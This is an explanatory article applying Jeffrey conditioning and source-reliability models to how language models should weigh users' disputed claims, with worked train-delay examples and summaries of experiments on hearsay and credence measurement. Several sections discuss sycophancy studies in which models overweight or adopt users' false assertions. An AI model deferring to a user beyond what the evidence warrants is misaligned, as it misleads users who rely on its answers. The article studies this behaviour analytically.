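# Jeffrey conditioning and source-reliability models of how language models weigh user testimony

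## What does it mean to treat a user's claim as evidence?

Users often dispute a language model's answer, and the model must then keep or revise its answer. Philosophers call an assertion offered to a listener testimony, and they have developed formal accounts of how far it should change the listener's beliefs. Jeffrey conditioning is a rule for updating on evidence that makes a claim more or less probable without settling it. Source-reliability models treat the speaker's accuracy as another unknown, which the listener estimates along with the probability that the claim is true. Both provide a standard for judging how a language model responds when a user says it is wrong.

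Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, exactly one of which is right, and a model gives A a probability of 0.80. The user then writes that the answer is B and offers no argument. This is some reason to doubt A, and its strength depends on how often this user is right.

### The arithmetic of a disagreement

The 0.80 is the model's credence in A, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The credence before the user speaks is the prior, and the credence afterwards is the posterior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two norms that most Bayesians accept. Credences in a full set of mutually exclusive possibilities should sum to 1. Someone who learns a fact should give zero credence to the possibilities it excludes, then scale up the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again.

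Write r for the user's reliability, the probability that the user's assertion on a question is correct, and let r be 0.7 whichever answer is right. Before the user speaks there are four possibilities:

- A is right and the user says A: 0.80 × 0.7 = 0.56
- A is right and the user says B: 0.80 × 0.3 = 0.24
- B is right and the user says B: 0.20 × 0.7 = 0.14
- B is right and the user says A: 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.06

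After the user says B, two possibilities remain. Either A is true, with joint probability 0.24, or B is true, with joint probability 0.14. The posterior credence in A is therefore 0.24/0.38, or 0.63. With r = 0.9, the joint probabilities are 0.08 and 0.18, and the credence in A falls to 0.31. In both cases, the only certain evidence is that the user said B, and B itself stays uncertain. Jeffrey conditioning instead starts from the changed credence in B.

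The same calculation is shorter in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.80 is odds of 4 to 1. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives it, one multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

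posterior odds of A = 4 × P(user says B, if A is right) / P(user says B, if B is right) = 4 × (1 − r)/r

For r = 0.7 this comes to 1.71, which is again a credence of 0.63. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so independent pieces of evidence add up. The log-odds of A start at 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4); a user with r = 0.7 lowers them by 0.85, and a user with r = 0.9 lowers them by 2.20. These amounts are the same however confident the model was to begin with, but the change in percentage points depends on the starting credence. The user with r = 0.7 lowers a credence of 0.80 by 17 points and a credence of 0.99 by little more than one. Several experiments therefore report a log-odds shift, the change in the log-odds of an answer after someone endorses it.

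| Reliability of the user (r) | Likelihood ratio in favour of B | Log-odds shift of B | Posterior credence in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 | 0.31 |

The table also contains the rule for switching. Let c be the model's prior credence in its own answer. The model should move to B once B is the more probable of the two, that is, once the posterior odds of A fall below 1:

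c/(1 − c) × (1 − r)/r < 1

Rearranged, this is r/(1 − r) > c/(1 − c), which is equivalent to r > c because odds rise with probability. The model should therefore switch only if the user's reliability exceeds the model's credence in its own answer. If the user is right 70 percent of the time, the model should lower its confidence in A but keep A as its answer.

The value of r should reflect how reliable the user is in the case at hand. Someone who is right on 90 percent of all questions may do no better than chance on the hard ones, and someone who objects only when sure is more reliable when objecting than in general. On a four-answer question, a user's errors are spread over three wrong options, so an endorsement of B carries more weight at the same r than it would with two answers. If the model's remaining 0.20 is spread evenly over the three other answers, the two effects cancel and the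 threshold is still 0.80. If all of it is on B, any r above 0.57 is enough.

### When a switch is a mistake

If the model is calibrated, the answers it holds at 0.80 are right 80 percent of the time. Over a hundred questions like the one above, a user with r = 0.9 will disagree with it on 26. The user will be right on 18 of those and the model on 8, so a model that switches every time gains 18 correct answers and loses 8. Switching was the best choice even on those 8, given the evidence the model had, though someone who looked only at them would see a model abandoning the truth because a person objected.

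In many experiments, the experimenter always plants a false claim and counts how often the model follows it. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports an experiment in which the prompt described a source as correct 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time and the source then endorsed a wrong option. According to the paper, adopting the answer of a source with 90 percent reliability does not establish too much deference, because from the model's side such a source is potential evidence. A model with a credence of 0.80 ought to adopt that answer.

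Researchers usually define factual sycophancy as endorsing a false claim because the user appears to believe it, when the model would otherwise reject it. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) instead locate the fault in giving the user's assertion more weight than its support warrants. They judge an update by the support available when the model makes it, regardless of the answer key, because the model has no access to the key. Good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer, and a bare assertion is sometimes true.

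This definition is better because it distinguishes cases that a count of wrong answers treats as the same. A model that drops a well-founded answer for a stranger's guess has made the same mistake whether or not the guess turns out to be correct. A model can also make this mistake without switching answers. Suppose it holds A at 0.95 and hears B from a user who is right 60 percent of the time. Its credence in A should fall to 0.93. If it falls to 0.60, the model has overreacted badly, but it still answers A, so a count of switches would miss the error. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of the usual measures in *BASIL*. They argue that a switch may be a rational response to what the user said, and that a drop in accuracy captures only switches to wrong answers, on questions with known answers.

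The definition is hard to apply because it requires knowing how much weight was warranted, and nobody knows r for an ordinary user. Shapira and colleagues concede this. They use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging whether an update is justified, without supposing that models follow it, and they leave open how much a user's claimed expertise or confidence should count. An experimenter can avoid this problem by stating the source's accuracy in the prompt. Atwell and colleagues instead test whether a model's posterior follows from the prior and likelihoods that the model itself gives. This works on moral or cultural questions with no agreed answer, but it is a weaker test, because a model that treated every speaker as right 99 percent of the time, and updated accordingly, would pass despite being far too credulous.

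### Reading a credence from a model

All of this assumes that one can find the 0.80. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish three techniques. One can ask the model the question a hundred times and count how often it answers A, look up the probability it assigns to the token "A" as its next output, or ask it to state its confidence as a percentage.

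Repeated sampling stays closest to what the model does, and it suits models that reason at length before answering because it needs only the final answer. However, it takes a lot of compute. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, ran every question 500 times per condition on Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B and 200 times on SmolLM3-3B, and chose small models partly to make this feasible. Even 500 runs can't measure extreme log-odds. A model that answers A every time would have infinite log-odds, so they add half a count to each side, which caps the measurable log-odds at about 6.9.

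The result also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the more likely tokens. The model computes a score x for each token and makes the token's probability proportional to e^(x/T), where T is the temperature. For a one-token answer, this divides the log-odds between A and B by T. A model that answers A in 80 percent of runs at T = 1 would do so in 94 percent at T = 0.5 and in 67 percent at T = 2, and any shift in log-odds would also be divided by T. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is the least arbitrary choice.

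Token probabilities can be measured without repeated sampling, but they depend heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and measured its token probability in different contexts, using five open models from the Llama, Mistral, Ministral and Qwen families. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt under which the model had produced the answer. Most of the difference came from the wording of the instruction. A user's objection also changes the preceding text, so a researcher who compares token probabilities before and after it has to keep the rest of the prompt the same. Otherwise, some of the apparent shift may have nothing to do with what the user claimed.

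Stated percentages are the easiest to collect, and they tend to be high. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports average stated confidence 25 to 60 points above the confidence in the token probabilities for the same items. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence as a number, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. The rank correlations between the three formats ran from −0.07 to 0.25. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, but chose to pass in over a quarter of those cases. The scoring scheme gave one point for a right answer and deducted two for a wrong one, which makes answering worthwhile at any credence above two thirds.

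High reported probabilities make updating harder to study. Jhang (2026) points out in *Hearsay or Fact?* that a model already reporting 100 percent cannot go up when it receives supporting information. Under Bayes' rule, it could never come down either. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of a single number made extreme answers rarer in all 15 configurations Jhang tested, including gpt-6.1-sol and claude-sonnet-5.5. In most of them, it also reduced the measured response to new information, by as much as 13.7 points.

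These discrepancies can change which answer the model should give. Suppose a model's credence in A is 0.80 when estimated by sampling, but its stated credence is 0.95, and a user with r = 0.9 says B. The model should switch to B if we use the sampled credence, but keep A, with credence 0.68, if we use the stated one.

### The objection that models have no beliefs

A sceptic will say that language models have no credences for any method to find. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants that language models are full of probabilities, but notes that these concern the next token, not how strongly anything is believed. Keeling and Street take credences to be mental states that help to explain behaviour. They find it plausible that language models have credences but regard the evidence as inconclusive. They add that even if language models do have them, the three techniques may fail to track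 them.

Researchers can ask whether a model weighs testimony correctly without deciding what, if anything, it believes. Atwell and colleagues use "belief" for the probability estimates that a model gives, and treat these as commitments in its behaviour, without assuming anything about an inner state. If a model outputs 0.7 for a claim and then 0.95 once it has the user's opinion and no other evidence, they call the pattern sycophantic, whatever the model's inner state. By the arithmetic above, that judgment is a little too quick, since the change would be correct for a user who is right 89 percent of the time.

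The approach does need a model's commitments to be consistent with one another, and the evidence that they are is better than the small Qwen2.5 models would suggest. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate context, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability contained all the information the model was using, the decision should reveal nothing more about the patient's true condition. It did reveal more, though only a little for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave each of nine models 16 different prompts about the same cases, which came from kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and social-science experiments. For the most capable models, a single inferred number per case predicted the answers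 to prompts the researchers had held back, and one stated probability recovered over 90 percent of that predictive power. The stated probability was a much poorer guide for weak models. Smolin and Wilder allow that a sceptic could accept all these results and still refuse to call the number a belief.

They also found that the stated probability depends on the conversation as much as on the model. When Gemma 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned several times about the same case, roughly half of the variation in their stated probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model happened to write. A model that has already concluded A may therefore give it a probability of 0.95 in one conversation and 0.65 in another, and a user who disagrees and has r = 0.8 should change the model's answer only in the second.

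## How does Jeffrey conditioning handle a claim that is only partly believed?

A user's claim can also bear on questions the user never mentioned. Suppose a traveller asking a model about the 8:15 train remarks that there is a signal fault on the line (X). Before the remark, the model's credence in the fault is 0.2. Its credence that the train will be late (H) is 0.9 if there is a fault and 0.3 if there is none, so its overall credence in a delay is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. The remark raises its credence in the fault to 0.6, a figure that depends on the traveller's reliability, so its credence in a delay should also rise.

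The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a rule for such cases in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Write P for the old credences, P′ for the new ones and q for the new credence in X:

P′(H) = P(H|X) × q + P(H|not-X) × (1 − q)

In this example, the rule gives 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.66. If the model became certain of the fault, q would be 1 and the rule would give 0.9, the same result as ordinary conditioning. For a claim with more than two possible answers, the sum has one term for each answer.

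### Rigidity

Part of the rule is true of any coherent set of credences. By the law of total probability, the new credence in H always equals P′(H|X) × q + P′(H|not-X) × (1 − q). Jeffrey's rule puts the old conditional credences in place of the new ones, so it is correct only if they are the same:

P′(H|X) = P(H|X) and P′(H|not-X) = P(H|not-X)

This condition is called rigidity. Jeffrey observes in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that it is necessary and sufficient for the rule. In the train example, the remark changes the model's estimate of how likely a fault is, but not of how badly faults delay trains. If the traveller had added that the fault was on a siding no passenger train uses, P(H|X) would have dropped, and the rule would have given the wrong answer if the model had kept using 0.9.

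The term "rigidity" comes from mechanics. In his chapter *Decision*, Jeffrey compares stable conditional credences to the rigid rods that transmit motion through a machine. He adds that rigidity, like the load limit of a bridge, holds only under normal conditions of use. Rigidity also holds in only one direction. The credence in a fault given a delay rises from 0.43 before the remark to 0.82 after it.

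Several mathematicians and philosophers have shown that, among all the new credences that satisfy rigidity and give X the value q, Jeffrey's are the closest to the old ones by various measures. Jeffrey thinks this result shows that the measures are adequate, rather than justifying the rule. In his view, coherence alone makes the rule correct wherever rigidity holds, and nothing justifies it where rigidity fails.

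### Why Jeffrey wanted the rule

Ordinary conditioning requires the reasoner to become certain of some sentence. Jeffrey argued that people often have no such sentence. In an example he takes from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, someone about to play a recording of Shakespeare knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and considers the two nearly equally likely. A few seconds of the voice raise the listener's credence that it is Gielgud to about 0.9. Something definite in the sound caused the change, but the listener can't describe it and wouldn't recognise a correct description if given one. Jeffrey denies that this is a failure of rationality, because people recognise faces, handwriting and food in the same way.

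The listener can still work out what her partial belief implies for other questions. Suppose she wonders whether the reader loved Vivien Leigh, and thinks the probability is 0.8 if he is Olivier and 0.1 if he is Gielgud. (Jeffrey says only that one figure is high and the other low.) Her credence that the reader loved Leigh falls from 0.45 to 0.17, although nothing she heard was about Leigh.

A language model that reads a user's message can condition on a sentence that is certain, namely that the user wrote these words. Jeffrey's main reason for giving up ordinary conditioning therefore does not apply, and the case for using his rule on testimony must be that it is simpler. Conditioning on the message directly requires the probability of the message under every combination of X and H, while Jeffrey's rule requires only q and the conditional credences the model already has.

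### When the two calculations agree

Let U be the fact that the traveller mentioned a signal fault. Suppose she would do so with probability 0.6 if there were a fault and 0.1 if there were not. Conditioning on U gives odds of 0.2 × 0.6 to 0.8 × 0.1, or 3 to 2, for the fault, which is the credence of 0.6 used above. For the delay, conditioning on U gives

P(H|U) = P(H|X and U) × 0.6 + P(H|not-X and U) × 0.4

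This matches Jeffrey's rule if U does not change the probability of H once we know whether there is a fault. In that case, P(H|X and U) equals P(H|X), which is 0.9, and both methods give 0.66.

The results differ when the message is evidence about H by some other route. Perhaps people mostly mention signal faults when they are already standing on a platform waiting for a late train. Let the traveller mention a fault with these probabilities:

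| | Train late | Train on time |
|---|---|---|
| Signal fault | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| No signal fault | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Averaged over late and punctual trains, the rate at which she mentions a fault is still 60 percent when there is one and 10 percent when there is none, so the credence in the fault is again 0.6. But the credence in a delay is now 0.86, while Jeffrey's rule would still give 0.66 because it leaves out the direct evidence her complaint provides about the train. Statements about the speaker often cause the same problem. For instance, the traveller's message is evidence about whether she knows anything about railways, even after one has checked the signals.

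Legal scholars recognized this structure long ago, because a witness's report is evidence for an event and the event is evidence for guilt. David Schum called reasoning through this kind of chain cascaded inference. Taroni, Garbolino and Bozza (2020), in *Coherently updating degrees of belief*, connect it to Jeffrey's rule. They distinguish hard evidence, which establishes that an event occurred, from soft evidence, which only gives the event a probability, and complain that most forensic writing on probability ignores soft evidence.

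The same two steps are useful when the speaker reports a credence rather than a flat assertion. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg describe a reader who gives a claim 40 percent credence and comes across a newspaper columnist who gives it 80. The reader first merges the two figures into a new credence, then uses Jeffrey's rule to adjust their other credences. The rule does not determine how to merge the figures. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that taking the midpoint is a poor choice if the order of reading two columns should not matter.

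The computer scientist Judea Pearl's method of virtual evidence replaces q with a likelihood ratio. It assumes an unspecified piece of evidence that favours X by a ratio of, say, 6 and bears on everything else only through X. With a prior of 0.2 for the fault, this gives the same credences as setting q to 0.6, which are 0.6 for the fault and 0.66 for the delay. With a prior of 0.5, it gives 0.86 for the fault, while setting q to 0.6 gives 0.6 whatever the prior. For testimony, it is usually better to specify the ratio, because it describes only the speaker, whereas q combines the speaker's reliability with the listener's prior.

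*Decision* contains a related version of Jeffrey's rule that uses multipliers. The remark multiplies the credence in a fault by 3 and the credence in no fault by 0.5. Given a delay, the probability of a fault is 0.43 and the probability of no fault is 0.57. Weighting the two multipliers by these probabilities gives a multiplier of 1.57 for the delay, which raises the credence in a delay from 0.42 to 0.66, as before. This version is convenient for someone who knows how often late trains involve a fault but has no settled opinion about how common faults are.

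### Jeffrey updates as ordinary conditioning

The listener in the Olivier example has no sentence to condition on, but one can ask whether there could have been one. Diaconis and Zabell answered this in 1982, and Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, restates their theorem. Take the old and new credences over a set of possibilities ω. Some larger probability space contains a proposition E such that conditioning on E turns the old credences into the new ones if and only if there is a number B for which

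P′(ω) ≤ B × P(ω) for every ω

If there are finitely many possibilities, this only requires that every possibility with a credence of zero stays at zero. Jeffrey's rule meets the requirement as long as it does not raise the credence in X or not-X from zero.

One can construct E by giving it the probability P′(ω)/(B × P(ω)) in each possibility ω. In the train example, credence triples in possibilities with a fault and halves in those without one, so B must be at least 3 to keep every probability at or below 1. If B = 5, E has probability 0.6 with a fault and 0.1 without one. The traveller mentions faults at these rates, so her message can serve as E. If B = 3, the probabilities are 1 and 1/6. Many different pieces of evidence would therefore produce the same update, provided each is 6 times as probable with a fault as without one.

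The theorem is a weak test of a single update. A model that was told about a signal fault and became more confident that the train would be on time would pass, since some imaginable E would justify that change. Huttegger's extension of the result to a set of possible new credences rules out more. The new credences can all come from learning some fact only if the old credence is a weighted average of them. The traveller mentions a fault with probability 0.2, which raises the credence in a fault to 0.6, and says nothing with probability 0.8, which lowers it to 0.1. The weighted average is 0.2, which equals the old credence. Now suppose that a user will either assert or deny X, and that a model's credence in X moves from 0.2 to 0.6 on the assertion and to 0.3 on the denial. No weighted average of 0.6 and 0.3 is 0.2, so no account of the user's reliability could justify both updates.

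According to Huttegger, David Lewis recommended ordinary conditioning for an idealised subject who is never mistaken about the evidence, and Jeffrey's rule for a fallible one. Huttegger replies that the contrast matters less than it seems, because a Jeffrey update that meets the averaging condition has an ideal counterpart that conditions on a proposition. He mentions Brian Skyrms's model of an automaton that conditions on propositions at a level its engineer can't inspect, so the engineer sees only shifts in probability. Researchers who question a language model from outside are in much the same position. They can measure its credences in X and H before and after a message, and the changes may fit Jeffrey's rule whatever the model computes internally.

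### A test of coherence

The rule makes a prediction that someone can check without knowing the right value of q. Let p be the old credence in X. Subtracting the old credence in H from the new one gives

P′(H) − P(H) = (q − p) × [P(H|X) − P(H|not-X)]

If the model learned X for certain, q would be 1, and the change would be (1 − p) times the same bracket. Dividing one change by the other removes the bracket, and H disappears with it:

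change after the report / change if X is known = (q − p)/(1 − p)

A reported claim should therefore move every other credence part of the distance that the same claim would move it if established, and that fraction should be the same for every credence. In the train example, the fraction is 0.4/0.8, or one half.

| Statement | Credence given a fault | Credence given no fault | Before | After the report | If the fault is known |
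|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The train is late | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| The traveller makes a tight connection | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| The platform is crowded | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The station café is open | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The fraction is constant when measured in percentage points, but not in log-odds. In log-odds, the probability of the delay moves 39 percent of the distance and that of the crowded platform moves 50 percent. Log-odds are the natural scale for the speaker's claim, but Jeffrey conditioning calculates the probability of each consequence as a weighted average of probabilities.

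If a report raises the credence in X even slightly, the credence in each statement moves in the direction it would move if X were known. If the report lowers the credence in X, for example because the speaker is a known liar, each credence moves in the opposite direction. The rule does not allow one report to move some credences toward the values they would have if X were known and others away from them.

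The fraction differs from claim to claim, even when the speaker is the same. Suppose the traveller's report of a fault has a likelihood ratio of 6. If the fault had a prior probability of 0.5, her report would move other credences 71 percent of the way to the values they would have if the fault were certain. If the prior were 0.05, it would move them only 20 percent of the way. An experimenter who averages over many claims should therefore expect implausible ones to lose more of their effect when they are presented as hearsay. A fair test of whether the fraction is constant would keep the claim fixed and vary the statements it bears on.

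### What models do with hearsay

Jhang made the closest available comparison, in the experiments that also tested five weighted estimates against one. The items came from a collection of everyday inferences based on image captions. Each has a situation, a hypothesis about it, and two further sentences, a strengthener that makes the hypothesis more likely and a weakener that makes it less likely. For example, if the street is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but a water-splashing festival nearby makes that less likely. Jhang introduced each further sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", then asked the model for the probability of the hypothesis. Jhang asked every question in a separate conversation, including the one that measured the model's prior.

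Jhang tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings, run in a particular way. Gemini 3.8 Flash counts twice because Jhang ran it at two levels of reasoning effort, and Qwen3-8B counts twice because Jhang ran it both locally and through an online service. The two local configurations answered all 240 items, and the others answered 120 each.

When the sentence was something the model had learned, the average probability moved in the right direction in all 15 configurations, by 16 to 29 points. When it was something someone had said, the probability moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less in 13 of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the largest reduction, from 28.9 points to 20.0. The difference for gpt-oss-120b was 0.9 points, too small to establish a direction, and Qwen3.5-4B moved slightly more when someone had said the sentence.

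Jhang also reported the strengtheners and weakeners separately for seven configurations, along with the share of answers that moved against the direction that human annotators had assigned:

| Configuration | Strengthener, learned → reported (points) | Weakener, learned → reported (points) | Moves in the wrong direction, learned → reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (local) | +15.9 → +15.0 | −21.3 → −18.3 | 14.6% → 17.3% |
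| OLMo-2-7B | +14.4 → +4.7 | −25.6 → −25.7 | 16.3% → 22.1% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | +25.9 → +23.3 | −24.7 → −16.5 | 9.2% → 11.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | +17.8 → +16.1 | −17.3 → −17.2 | 16.3% → 19.2% |
| claude-sonnet-5.5 | +25.4 → +24.0 | −18.6 → −13.9 | 7.9% → 12.5% |
| gemini-3.8-flash, low effort | +26.9 → +25.5 | −26.4 → −19.6 | 6.2% → 9.2% |
| gemini-3.8-flash, high effort | +27.9 → +24.9 | −28.7 → −23.5 | 5.0% → 7.9% |

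Jeffrey's rule predicts the smaller average movement. The differences between strengtheners and weakeners may also be consistent with it. For claude-sonnet-5.5, strengtheners kept 94 percent of their effect when presented as hearsay, and weakeners kept 75 percent. A coherent reasoner would show such a gap if weakeners are the less expected sentences, such as one that mentions a water-splashing festival on a wet street. This explanation is a guess, because nobody asked the models how probable the sentences were. It also can't explain the results for OLMo-2, where strengtheners lost two thirds of their effect and weakeners lost none.

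The moves in the wrong direction are harder to reconcile with the rule. They became more common in all seven configurations, and Jhang concludes that hearsay changes the direction of some updates as well as shrinking them. That would break the rule unless "someone said" sometimes makes a model doubt the claim more than it did before. This is possible, because English speakers use the phrase to distance themselves from what follows.

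Part of the increase could be noise. When the true movement is smaller, random variation flips the measured direction in more answers. Asking Qwen3-8B the same question twice gave probabilities that differed by 9.6 points on average. Noise is a less convincing explanation for claude-sonnet-5.5, whose measured movement varied by only 1.4 points between repetitions, but its increase amounts to about 11 answers out of 240. The annotations are also imperfect. Jhang checked 20 similar items by hand and agreed with the assigned direction on 17.

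The wording may also break rigidity. If the hypothesis is that a man in a photograph is alone, "someone said" suggests that another person is there, whatever claim follows. A model that took this into account would be right to depart from Jeffrey's rule.

The design can't test whether the fraction is constant, because it pairs each sentence with only one hypothesis. A test would need several hypotheses per sentence, and it would help to ask for the model's credence in the sentence too. The study also doesn't show whether the models trusted hearsay too much or too little. Jhang declines to judge this because the annotators recorded only the direction in which each sentence should move the hypothesis, not how far. For gpt-6.1-sol, hearsay had 79 percent of the effect of an established fact. If the model was following Jeffrey's rule, its average credence in what an unnamed person said must have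 been roughly 0.8 or higher. That may be reasonable for a harmless remark about a street scene.

Jhang found one more sign that models distinguish hearsay from fact. A probability from Jeffrey's rule has two sources of doubt, whether X is true and whether H would follow, so a model listing several estimates of H should spread them more widely after a report of X than after X is stated as fact. The spread was 6 to 11 percent wider in the five configurations Jhang ran through command-line agents, including gpt-6.1-sol and claude-sonnet-5.5. These differences were under two points, and Jhang looked for them only after seeing the main results.

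Few other studies test whether models that revise a belief also revise what follows from it, and their results are mixed. Jhang describes an experiment by Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), who gave people and three frontier models an everyday rule, an instance of it and a counterexample. The models revised the rule about as often as people did, but almost never extended the revision to related beliefs. In the terms used here, the fraction for those beliefs was close to zero. However, the counterexample was a fact rather than someone's claim, so the models' failure was in working out the consequences, not in how much they trusted a source.

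Jhang also reports that Imran and colleagues (2025) read prior, likelihood and posterior from the token probabilities of models in five families and measured how well the three fitted together. The fit improved with model size, with a correlation of 0.91 between the coherence score and the logarithm of the number of parameters. None of these models had instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so the result may not apply to the models people talk to. Yuan and colleagues (2025) collected forecasts before and after a news item for 1,613 question-article pairs and concluded that models change their forecasts too little. Jhang notes that their main text does not directly compare the size of the models' changes with that of human forecasters.

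### Doubting the source afterwards

Suppose the model has raised its credence in a fault to 0.6, and the traveller then mentions that she was reading yesterday's service notice. Her remark is no longer evidence about today, so the credence should return to 0.2. Jonathan Weisberg argued in *Commutativity or Holism?* (2009) that Jeffrey's rule prevents this. His argument was about perception. Miller, a philosopher at Rice University, discusses a version in which someone sees the colour of a bicycle and later has reason to doubt their colour vision.

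The argument depends on rigidity. Let D be the statement that the notice is yesterday's. Before the traveller speaks, D is independent of X, because the date on her notice has no connection with today's signals. Let the credence in D be 0.2, so that P(D|X) and P(D|not-X) are also 0.2. Rigidity keeps both of these fixed when the credence in X rises to q. The new credence in D is then 0.2 × q + 0.2 × (1 − q), which is still 0.2, and

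P′(X|D) = P′(D|X) × q / P′(D) = 0.2 × q / 0.2 = q

Learning that the notice is out of date leaves the credence in the fault at 0.6, where the worthless remark had put it. Ordinary conditioning on X has the same property, because it also preserves credences conditional on X.

Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied the rule to the wrong set of possibilities. The traveller's remark is informative only if her notice is current, so hearing it connects D and X, and rigidity fails for the simple division into fault and no fault. Wagner argues that with a suitable division, Jeffrey's rule allows exactly the later corrections Weisberg wanted.

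In the example, suppose a traveller with yesterday's notice mentions a fault 20 percent of the time, whether or not there is one today. With today's notice, she mentions a fault 70 percent of the time if there is one and 7.5 percent of the time if there isn't. Overall, she still mentions a fault 60 percent of the time when there is one and 10 percent of the time when there isn't.

| Possibility | Before the remark | After conditioning on the remark | After Jeffrey's rule on fault and no fault alone |
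|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, today's notice | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Fault, yesterday's notice | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| No fault, today's notice | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| No fault, yesterday's notice | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Both updates give the fault a credence of 0.6. They give different results once the model learns that the notice is yesterday's, which leaves only the rows with yesterday's notice. After conditioning on the remark, those rows have credences of 0.04 with a fault and 0.16 without, so the credence in a fault returns to 0.2 and the credence in a delay to 0.42. After Jeffrey's rule on the two-way division, they have credences of 0.12 and 0.08, so the credence in a fault stays at 0.6. Applying Jeffrey's rule to all four possibilities, with the new credences in the middle column, would also give the right answer.

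Other philosophers agree that Weisberg's conclusion is too strong, but for different reasons. Miller argues that conditioning is only one part of the Bayesian account of perceptual learning, and that the other part need not keep the two beliefs independent. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, defends Jeffrey's rule and two rival theories of belief that Weisberg also criticised. Lange (2024), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*, also argues that Weisberg's argument fails. Gallow gives Weisberg more credit. He attributes the problem to evidence whose meaning depends on a background theory, such as the theory that one's eyes are working, and says that neither ordinary conditioning nor Jeffrey's rule covers such evidence. His own updating rule reduces to ordinary conditioning when the evidence does not depend on theory.

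Wagner's reply is convincing for testimony, but anyone who uses the four-way division has to represent the state of the source explicitly before the doubt arises. One cannot work out from rigidity alone which doubts to allow for. Jeffrey noted that rigidity holds automatically if one divides the possibilities so finely that each settles every question, but that using the rule this way is simply starting again from scratch. Taroni and colleagues describe the same choice in forensic work. An analyst can take the chain of custody of a DNA sample for granted as background, or make it part of the evidence and give it a probability.

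A language model has an advantage here over the person looking at the bicycle. The traveller's message is still in the conversation when the doubt arises, so the model can return to its prior and condition on the message and the correction together. It loses this advantage if it keeps the conclusion but discards the message. Suppose an assistant saves a note that there is probably a signal fault, without recording the source. When it later learns that the traveller had been reading an old notice, nothing links the note to her, so its credence in the fault will stay at 0.6.

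## How do epistemologists model a speaker of unknown reliability?

The traveller's remark about a signal fault was informative only if she was reading today's notice, and a listener who kept in mind that she might not be could correct the mistake later. Epistemologists have built general models that similarly treat the speaker's reliability as a second unknown alongside the claim. In these models, a single assertion changes the listener's credence in both. The models also provide the new credence in the claim, which Jeffrey's rule takes as given.

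### True reports and false alarms

If a speaker's accuracy r is known, their assertion multiplies the odds of the claim by r/(1 − r). This assumes that the speaker is equally accurate whether the claim is true or false. Without that assumption, the assertion multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio T/F, where T is the probability that the speaker asserts the claim if it is true and F is the probability that they assert it if it is false.

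Suppose two users check a model's answers, of which 20 percent are wrong. A cautious user objects to 20 percent of the wrong answers and 2 percent of the right ones. A habitual objector objects to 95 percent of the wrong answers and 50 percent of the right ones. An objection from the cautious user has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the credence that the answer is wrong from 0.20 to 0.71. An objection from the habitual objector has a ratio of 1.9 and raises it only to 0.32. Silence from the habitual objector is stronger evidence than silence from the cautious user, since it lowers the credence from 0.20 to 0.02 rather than to 0.17.

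Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, measure the reliability of an assertion as 1 − F/T. The measure is 0 for a source that answers at random and 1 for one that never asserts a falsehood. The cautious user scores 0.9 despite missing most of the errors. Bovens and Hartmann add that a consistent liar is very informative to a listener who knows about the lying, because the listener can believe the opposite.

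Other sources err in only one direction. Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, give the example of randomized tests for prime numbers. These tests always pass a prime, so a failure proves that the number is composite. The best known of them passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds that the number is prime by at least 4. Haenni and Hartmann also stress that a model of a source describes what the listener knows about it, which may be much simpler than how the source works.

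### Reliable or random

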